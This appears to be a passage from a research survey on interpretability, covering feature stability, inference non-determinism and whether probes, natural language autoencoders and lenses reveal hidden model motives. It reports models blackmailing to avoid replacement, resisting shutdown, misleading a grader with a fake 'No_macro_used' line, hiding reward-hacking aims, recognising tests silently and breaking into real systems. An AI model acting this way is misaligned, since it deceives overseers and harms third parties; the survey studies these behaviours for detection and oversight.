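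Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, about 75 per cent of the features in one SAE reappeared in another. Their SAEs were smaller and their matching rule less strict, so this isn't necessarily an improvement. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were rarer and often responded to punctuation or fragments of words.

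Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in each SAE, so they were not just noise. One SAE might describe a plane with a horizontal and a vertical direction and another with two diagonals, and both pairs would be correct.

### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses. Méloux and colleagues make a similar point with an example from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same results. An explanation that helps people predict or change a model can be worth having even when another would do equally well.

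This is a good reply as long as the rival explanations agree about whatever matters. Either account of XOR is enough to predict the output. But anyone who plans to edit an intermediate step, or who claims that the network never performs a certain step, needs to know which account is true of the network.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by testing their methods on networks whose workings they already know. A program called Tracr turns human-written code into the weights of a transformer. These weights look unnatural, so InterpBench retrains the networks to behave more like ordinary ones while keeping the known circuit.

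*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 84 of these circuits, with 163 labelled parts in total. In one circuit, an MLP marks each "x" in a text and an attention head averages the marks, which gives the fraction of x's so far. The agents received each circuit with some examples, ran experiments, and had to say what each part did and what the whole circuit was for.

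The best agent chose the right one of five role labels for 79 per cent of the parts, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common label. The best agent at naming the task got 83 per cent right. The agents did worse at describing parts in their own words, where the top score was 0.59 out of 1. Stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. The circuits were also tiny, averaging about two parts each.

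Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) rank methods mainly on ordinary language models in *MIB*. In their tests of locating a given concept, SAE features did no better than plain neurons, and a method that learns from labelled examples did best. They know the true circuit in only one of their five models, so most of the ranking relies on faithfulness scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a later contest, in which combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects improved the search for circuits.

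Testing a method on networks with known circuits can show that the method is bad, since one that fails on a two-part circuit is unlikely to succeed on a large model. Success on InterpBench is harder to interpret because its training discourages parts outside the circuit from contributing, so its networks probably have fewer rival explanations than naturally trained ones.

### What a safety claim needs

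An explanation used only to decide what to test next needs little evidence. A pattern in the examples that activate a neuron most strongly is enough, provided somebody then tries to refute it. The "third item" account of Chinchilla was a good hypothesis by this standard, because it led to a test that exposed its limits.

Suppose instead that a developer calls a model safe to release because a certain circuit makes it refuse harmful requests. Méloux and colleagues would have researchers state what an explanation is meant to cover, report its uncertainty, compare it with the results from altered or random networks, and ask whether the evidence singles it out. A safety claim should meet all these conditions and some stricter ones:

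- The developer should predict the model's behaviour in advance on inputs chosen to break the explanation, such as jailbreaks and unusual formats. A fresh sample of ordinary requests isn't enough.
- The circuit's effect should hold up under several kinds of ablation and patching, using activations that the model really produces.
- Somebody should search deliberately for rival explanations, as Chen and colleagues did. The model has to be safe under every rival that passes the tests, because nobody knows which one is true.
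- The developer should report how much of the behaviour the circuit leaves unexplained and how often its predictions fail.

The last condition requires a lot of testing. If an explanation makes no mistakes in n independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. So 3,000 correct predictions in a row support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000, and a claim of fewer than one in a million needs 3 million. The figure holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so it doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

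## What randomness in outputs does and does not prevent

A count of passed tests means less if a model can pass a test today and fail the same one tomorrow. Potts called neural networks "closed, deterministic systems", yet anyone who asks a chatbot the same question twice may get two different answers. One might conclude that there is no fixed mechanism for researchers to find. Whether that follows depends on where the variation comes from, and people use the word "non-determinism" for at least four things:

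- sampling, the random draw that picks each token from the model's probabilities
- rounding errors, which change slightly with how busy a server is
- the environment, such as tools and web pages that give an agent different results on different days
- training, because two training runs can produce different networks that behave alike

### Sampling

The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. If token i has the logit zᵢ and the temperature is T, the token's probability is

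pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …)

In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word vocabulary, the logits were 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Temperature changes the probabilities as follows:

| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 32% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 44% | 33% | 15% | 8% |
| 2 | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% |

As T approaches zero, the probability of "all" approaches 100 per cent, so "temperature zero" means always taking the most likely token.

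The weights and the prompt determine the logits, and the draw happens outside the network. An explanation of why "all" scores 1.2 and "the" scores 0.9 therefore still holds when the program draws "the". The draw is usually repeatable too, because a seed determines the random numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a feature that lets users set a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable at any temperature.

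This answers the question for a single token, but models that write out long reasoning are harder to explain. Each token they sample becomes part of the input for the next, so the random choices affect the rest of the computation. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that to understand why such a model acted, researchers need to study the distribution of reasoning it might have written, rather than one sample.

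The team tested this on a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. For each of four models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that had led to blackmail, cut them off before a given sentence, and generated 100 continuations. If the content of the deleted sentence came back later, they removed it again. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" stopped reappearing after about one to four removals, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan mattered more, though someone who had read only one transcript might well have attributed the blackmail to self-preservation.

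Sampling can also spread a cause's effect over many small choices. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected cases where its reasoning led to that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Tracing the circuit behind any one token would have revealed only a small part of the hint's influence.

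So researchers have to explain how often a model does something, and they may be able to estimate this partly from its activations. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each prompt from four open-weight models. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23 and 88 per cent of prompts led to more than one outcome, such as refusing in some answers and complying in others. Probes on activations from partway through the reasoning predicted the more likely outcome with 64 to 91 per cent accuracy.

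Even a perfect probe would have scored below 100 per cent, because the researchers estimated each likelihood from ten continuations. If the true chance of a behaviour is 60 per cent, it will appear in five or fewer of ten continuations more than a third of the time, and the correct prediction will count as a mistake. The small sample also weakens the paper's most striking example, in which a model complied in seven of ten continuations after a first sentence beginning "Okay, so I need to" and in four of ten after one beginning "Alright, so I need to". A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

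### Rounding and server load

Output can vary even at temperature zero. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported 80 different answers when the same large Qwen3 model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

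The variation begins with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

A language model's operations normally add numbers in a fixed order for a batch of a given size. But a server processes many users' requests together, and the fastest way to divide up a sum depends on how many requests are in the batch. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab found that this variation doesn't come from the thousands of processing units on a graphics chip finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation.

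*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed makes the random draw repeatable but doesn't remove rounding differences, which requires changing the server's software. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication, so that they divide up each request's sums in the same way whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical.

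In a speed test, the first version took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 short requests instead of 26, or 62 per cent longer. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34 per cent within weeks. By November 2026, Xin, Feng and colleagues had reduced it to between 4 and 17 per cent on two models, after tuning the system for the expected load (*Detent*, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes building such kernels into the model's software and reports minimal overhead. Operators can therefore remove this kind of variation with a fairly small slowdown, as long as they keep the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can also change a model's answers.

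Rounding has little effect on what researchers read inside a model as long as the text stays the same, according to a direct test in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026). Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews and spam messages from the activations of three models, then varied the batch size and numerical precision. When the probes read the prompt, only 0.076 per cent of their classifications changed. When they read the twentieth token of the model's answer, 0.15 per cent changed if two runs had written the same tokens, and 12.9 per cent changed if the runs had written different ones.

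In a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size altered the first token of 2.1 per cent of the model's answers but only 0.14 per cent of probe verdicts on the same activations. A model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, and the top two are often almost tied, whereas few reviews are that close to a probe's boundary. With more precise 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered no tokens or verdicts. The tasks were easy, the models were small and the batches were no larger than 16. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they must make finer distinctions.

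Rounding mostly matters when the model gives two options almost equal scores. A good explanation of the 103rd token in the Feynman answers would include the near-tie between "Queens" and "New York", which would also explain why the answers varied.

Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because near-ties can also occur when their routers choose experts. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) notes that in such a case an ordinary system may send the same token to different experts on different runs. Different neurons would then process the token, so an explanation that named the neurons from one run would be wrong about the next. The order of addition doesn't affect a sum of whole numbers, so the paper's integer-only system chooses the same experts on every machine.

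It is unclear how often rounding changes the choice of experts. *Variational Routing* (2026) found that even tiny amounts of noise sharply changed which experts a router picked, but the researchers added that noise deliberately. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model on one prompt in five batch settings. The ordinary model produced two distinct answers and the mixture-of-experts model produced four. The researchers did not get the same numbers when they repeated the test, though the mixture-of-experts models still varied at least as much as the ordinary ones. Anyone explaining a behaviour of a mixture-of-experts model should record which experts were active and check whether the explanation holds when other experts are active.

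### How small chances add up

A single changed token can be trivial, but every later token depends on it. Suppose that two runs that have matched so far have a 0.1 per cent chance of diverging at each token. The chance that they have diverged after n tokens is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent after 100 tokens, 63 per cent after 1,000, and more than 99.99 per cent after 10,000.

In real models, this risk varies from token to token. The Feynman answers all matched for 102 tokens, then diverged where the top candidates for the next token were nearly tied. In Khatri's 16-bit runs, changing the batch size made a quarter of the answers diverge by the twentieth token, which would correspond to a constant risk of about 1.4 per cent per token.

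Ordinary sampling makes a long text far less predictable. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the chance that a 100-token answer contains only the most likely tokens is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A researcher who understood every step perfectly could calculate these probabilities but would still almost certainly fail to predict the whole text. A better account of the mechanism wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the many random draws.

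Differences in wording often don't matter, since "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct. They matter more when a model works as an agent and its words lead to actions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. Runs on the same problem typically diverged within the first 1 per cent of their length, even at temperature zero.

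In one pair of runs, a Qwen3 agent had to add a function to the web framework Django. Its reasoning was identical in both runs for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, so it failed. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

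Nobody could have predicted by studying the model which run would succeed, but the success rate was fairly stable. One agent solved between 18.2 and 21.4 per cent of the problems in each of ten attempts at the whole set. Another agent solved 34.4 per cent on average. Given five tries, it would solve 52.9 per cent of the problems at least once and 15.5 per cent every time, which leaves 37 per cent that it would solve on some tries and fail on others.

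This also affects how researchers test explanations. If someone switches off a component and the agent's score falls by two percentage points, the fall could easily be chance when there was only one run before and one after. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each version, and a one-point difference takes 36.

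### Tools, web pages and other agents

An agent's input also includes search results, files and messages from other agents. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that small differences in what tools return can lead an agent to take different steps, even if its model always picks the most likely token. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses ten simulated tools that behave the same way in every run to measure how much variation comes from the model itself. Real tools would add to that variation.

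When the environment changes, the same mechanism responds to a different input, so in principle an explanation of the mechanism still applies. If an agent buys a train ticket whenever the fare is below £100, that rule explains why it bought one at £90 on Monday and didn't at £140 on Tuesday. But predicting Wednesday's decision also requires knowing Wednesday's fare. For an agent that deals with thousands of web pages and with other agents that react to it, there may be no quicker way to find out what it will do than to run the agent and everything it interacts with, which is the worry about computational irreducibility.

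Investigating something that has already happened is much easier. If the developer has saved the full transcript, including tool outputs, an investigator can feed it back into the model and record the activations at every step. The random sampling doesn't need to be reproduced, because the transcript already contains the tokens it produced. Khatri likewise suggests running generated text back through the model under fixed conditions before applying a probe. Rounding may make the activations differ slightly from the originals, but the results for matching text suggest that this would rarely change a probe's classification. Mixture-of-experts models need more care, since a replay could send some tokens to different experts.

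Developers can use transcripts to investigate why an agent attacked a server last week, or to check its activations for warning signs as it works. But transcripts don't let them promise that the agent will never attack a server, because that depends on situations it hasn't met yet.

### Different training runs

Sampling, rounding and the environment don't change a model's weights, but training again from another seed produces a network with different weights. This does not undermine an explanation of a finished model, whose weights are fixed, but it is unclear how much of that explanation researchers can reuse for the next model. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training, points out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they usually don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium or in a copy trained from another seed.

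Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 designs of small GPT-style models, each from 5 or 50 different random starts. They matched each attention head in one copy with the head in the same layer of another copy that distributed its attention most similarly, then scored the similarity, with identical heads scoring 1. In one eight-layer design, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Unstable heads in later layers also tended to matter more to the model's predictions than those in earlier layers, though these correlations were small and noisy.

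The residual stream varied less than the heads that write to it, which suggests that different heads can produce similar overall results. Weight decay, a standard training technique that keeps weights small, made the heads in deeper models much more alike with almost no loss of performance. Developers could therefore make findings more reusable by changing how they train models. The study measured only where heads direct their attention, and its largest model had 124 million weights.

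Other work finds more consistency. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked one simple type of attention head through the training of small Pythia models and found that the heads developed on a very similar schedule whatever the seed. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), four small models trained from different seeds had strikingly similar large-scale structure.

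Two models may also learn the same features but store them in different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found this in a two-layer transformer and in Pythia-70M, where the features of two training runs matched only after a rotation. If one model represents French text as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), a quarter turn converts one into the other. A probe or steering direction taken from the first model would fail on the second until somebody worked out the rotation, but the knowledge that a French feature exists would carry over.

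Models from different developers also seem to have much in common. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE for four models with about a billion weights each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four used the same list of features. The shared SAE captured 96.6 per cent as much of the variation in the models' activations as SAEs trained separately for each model. Descriptions of the features carried over between models, and the researchers could add new models without changing the list.

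This is good evidence that the models represent much of the same information, but weaker evidence that they compute with it in the same way. Training pushed the four encoders to agree, because features selected for one model also had to help rebuild the activations of the others. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared list can be learned for the models they tested. Longer lists of features are also less reproducible, even for a single model. When *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared SAEs trained from different seeds, 92 per cent of features matched in a list of 512, but only 55 per cent in a list of 32,768.

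A developer who has found the circuit behind refusals in one model therefore has a good idea of what to look for in its successor. But the heads, neurons and directions will probably differ, so the developer would have to find them again and repeat the tests before relying on the circuit in a safety claim.

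## Whether looking inside detects what outputs hide

Google DeepMind quickly found out why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown because the model had written down the conflict behind its behaviour. Lindsey warns that newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra may write down less about the reasons for their behaviour.

A model's output can also leave out its motive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for a coding task ruled out macros, a kind of shorthand in code. The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Its output never mentioned a grader, but when the researchers translated its activations into text, the translation described the line as a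 way to mislead a grader.

Anyone who compared the script with the instructions could have caught the macro, so only the apparent motive was hidden. Internal methods are worth the effort if they reveal something that a careful reader of the output would miss and that no simpler method would reveal.

### Sparse autoencoders against a plain probe

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs beat a simpler method, linear probes, at detecting harmful intent in users' messages from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe can give weight to every number in the residual stream, while the SAE-based probes used only one or a few SAE features.

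The team expected the SAE-based probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

The probes' training set had about 4,000 messages. Many of the harmful ones included a jailbreak, such as an instruction to play a character. Some harmless ones looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 messages from other datasets. It used jailbreaks, and ways of making harmless messages look harmful, that the probes hadn't seen in training.

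The researchers scored each probe by how often it would rank a random harmful message above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and over 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar messages but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

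Another test suggests that this is partly because the SAE discards information that the probe needs. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly with only a few features.

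The SAEs did help expose a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless training messages responded to question marks. Only the harmless messages contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. The team removed this and similar clues from the data, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour. It also concluded that linear probes worked well enough, and used little enough compute, to monitor leading models for unsafe behaviour.

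The team acknowledged that one experiment on one task wouldn't justify such a broad change, but other groups had reached similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple baselines could match SAEs even at spotting flaws in datasets. They write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results for SAEs kept misleading them at first, but the advantage disappeared whenever they found a strong baseline.

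In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), however, SAE-based probes beat plain ones when researchers took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. This method should help most when the evidence is scattered through a long message. It improved Smith and colleagues' results only a little, perhaps because Gemma's activations at the token that ends the user's turn already combined the relevant information.

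All these experiments compare one way of reading activations with another. The harmful messages were visible in the text, so the results don't show whether activations reveal anything missing from it. A probe also needs labelled examples, and developers have none for a problem they haven't thought of.

### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't need labels. An SAE rewrites an activation as a list of features that somebody then has to interpret, whereas an NLA rewrites it as a few short passages of English. It works like this:

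1. The researchers record an activation (here, the whole list of numbers for one token) from a middle or late layer of the model they want to study.
2. A second model, the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the first. It receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted where one token's list of numbers would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, consists of the early layers of another copy. It reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
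4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. It adjusts the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to accurate reconstructions.

The researchers report accuracy as the share of variation explained. If always guessing the average activation gave an error of 0.5, and an NLA had an error of 0.15, the NLA would explain 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 70 per cent of the variation. Their trained NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent.

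This objective doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of ordinary texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Opus to focus on what a language model would need to predict the next words. A penalty during the main training also helped keep the verbalizer's writing readable.

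To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, the team paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. Accuracy dropped only slightly, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers run safety tests to learn how a model will behave in real use, so a test can mislead them if the model recognises it. They usually notice this only when the model mentions it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it, and that Kyle is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail Kyle and expressed no suspicion in its reasoning, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

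Nobody can observe what the model represents about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three checks. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens in the model's responses, and counted the model as aware of being tested if another model judged that any of the descriptions referred to a test.

The researchers first compared tests with real use. The model counted as aware of being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those it never mentioned it. In ordinary coding sessions the figure was 4 per cent, or 2 transcripts out of 50, and both were conversations about designing tests. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so a test with a rate slightly above 5 per cent may not differ from ordinary use.

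They also steered Opus 4.6 along a direction associated with being tested. On all six tests they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. This shows that the descriptions respond to a signal researchers add, but it is weaker evidence that the descriptions are right about signals that arise on their own.

For the last check, the team had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

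Together the checks make it likely that the descriptions pick up something real. The finding's importance for safety depends on what counts as awareness. One description counted as awareness was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which refers to a well-known science benchmark. Recognising the style of a benchmark question doesn't require suspecting a test of honesty.

On the blackmail test, the model mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected that it suspected a test. Sampling only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long may explain some of the misses, but the NLA's descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even next to the words in which the model voiced it. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare tests or conditions.

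They accept that simpler methods might also work, including linear probes or asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. They object that a model asked this might lie, or might work out the answer only when it hears the question.

### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku from an earlier study of hidden aims. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

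An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to notice the chocolate and also find the cause, by establishing that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any training data. Typically an agent would ask for a recipe, notice the chocolate in it, and find descriptions of the response that mentioned "known reward model biases". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also trained an SAE on the same general text as the NLA. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the broader idea of reward model biases, and it didn't reliably help the agents.

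This partly answers the concern of Nanda and colleagues that some successful approaches in the earlier study amounted to a search for odd documents. Search alone still worked just as well when agents could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the fake documents. They often found the documents almost immediately by looking for "reward model", and an NLA added nothing. When the agents could search all the training data, they tended to look in the wrong part, and an NLA helped.

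The researchers knew which layer to examine because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to train a separate NLA for each of several layers.

The NLA also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had indirectly learned from the fake documents. Its statements about reward models may come from that learning as well as from the activation it is describing. This matters little to an auditor who wants to find the secret by any means, but more to someone who wants to know what the model was computing at a particular moment.

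### False details in the descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, one description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions' claims against the text. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject. The rate of false claims hardly changed during training.

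True claims are more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim also damages the reconstruction more, on average, but this difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions rather than relying on single details.

These checks work only for claims about the text, because anyone can compare those claims with the text itself. They can't verify whether a model was trying to mislead a grader, and the verbalizer is itself a language model that may infer a plausible motive from whatever else the activation contains. The researchers admit that an NLA could describe structure that isn't there, and that linear probes and SAEs are probably less prone to this because they are much simpler.

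Researchers can partly test a description by editing it. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded Opus 4.6 for even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions of one token, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it in a random direction. This suggests that the description captured something that influenced the choice. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

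NLAs may also miss information in the activations. A model with a backdoor behaves differently when its input contains a secret trigger, but it may be unable to describe that trigger even if other methods can find it in the activations.

Another obstacle is the amount of computation NLAs require. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript could take 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts. They also rule out using NLAs on every token a model produces during training.

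### The Jacobian lens

A much cheaper way to translate activations into words is the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Shone and Dunlap used to read what neurons add.

An older method, the logit lens, multiplies an activation from a middle layer directly by the model's output table, as if the remaining layers did nothing. But a model may represent a concept differently halfway through than at the end. The J-lens corrects for this with a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final stream changes when each number in the earlier layer changes slightly. Researchers calculate these tables at many token positions and average them. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains that they read a new activation by multiplying it by the average table and then applying the model's usual final steps. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

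For example, suppose raising one number in the middle layer by 0.1 raises a number in the final stream by 0.2 at one position and 0.4 at another. The rates are 2 and 4, which average 3, so the lens translates an activation of 0.5 into 1.5.

Outliers can distort averages like this. If a third position had a rate of −30, the average would be −8 and the reading would change from 1.5 to −4. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, that deals with this problem. Ayonrinde and Lindsey sort the activations at each layer into clusters, calculate a separate table for each cluster, and learn how much weight to give each table. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The method also filters out words that appear for spurious reasons. The result is still a single table per layer. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's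 reasoning more reliably than the original did.

A developer could run the lens continuously because each reading takes only a few multiplications. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an analysis of how much computation the lens needs, estimates that it adds almost none while a model is writing, provided it checks for only a small set of words. But a word gives an investigator less information than a sentence. A high score for "test" could mean that the model has recognised a safety test or that the user is revising for an exam, and an NLA description might distinguish the two.

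The lens also finds only what the model could put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the small part of brain activity that a person can report, such as a plan to go shopping. Other processes, such as adjusting posture, happen without the person noticing. If a similar process in a model caused bad behaviour, the lens would probably miss it.

### Investigating what models did

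Text searches rather than internal methods uncovered most of the cyber incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026. In four of them, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these four cases. Anthropic found the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, reduced these to 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

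NLAs couldn't have done this job. Even one description per transcript would have come to as many as 240 billion tokens.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

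Internal evidence is more useful for explaining such incidents than for finding them. A model that represents its target as part of a simulation and one that represents it as real could type the same commands. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning, and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A transcript may not be enough to distinguish motivated reasoning from an honest mistake.

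The pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 gives a more detailed example of how internal evidence can help. In one test, a user asked for a sum whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a calculation tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different answer. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

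To check this, the researchers traced the circuit. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active before the tool call, influenced the answer more than a feature for 92 that was active on the tool's output. This is good evidence about where the answer came from, but weaker evidence about whether the model was being deceptive, because that conclusion still depends on how people read the descriptions.

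Another investigation produced firmer evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with replies still in the original language. The strange replies were visible in the output, but the descriptions helped the researchers work out where to look for the cause.

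### Monitors in daily use

A monitor for daily use must use little compute and raise few enough alarms for people to check. In June 2026, Anthropic described how its researchers find SAE features that are active in worrying transcripts and then use them as probes on other transcripts. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern only grammar or wording.

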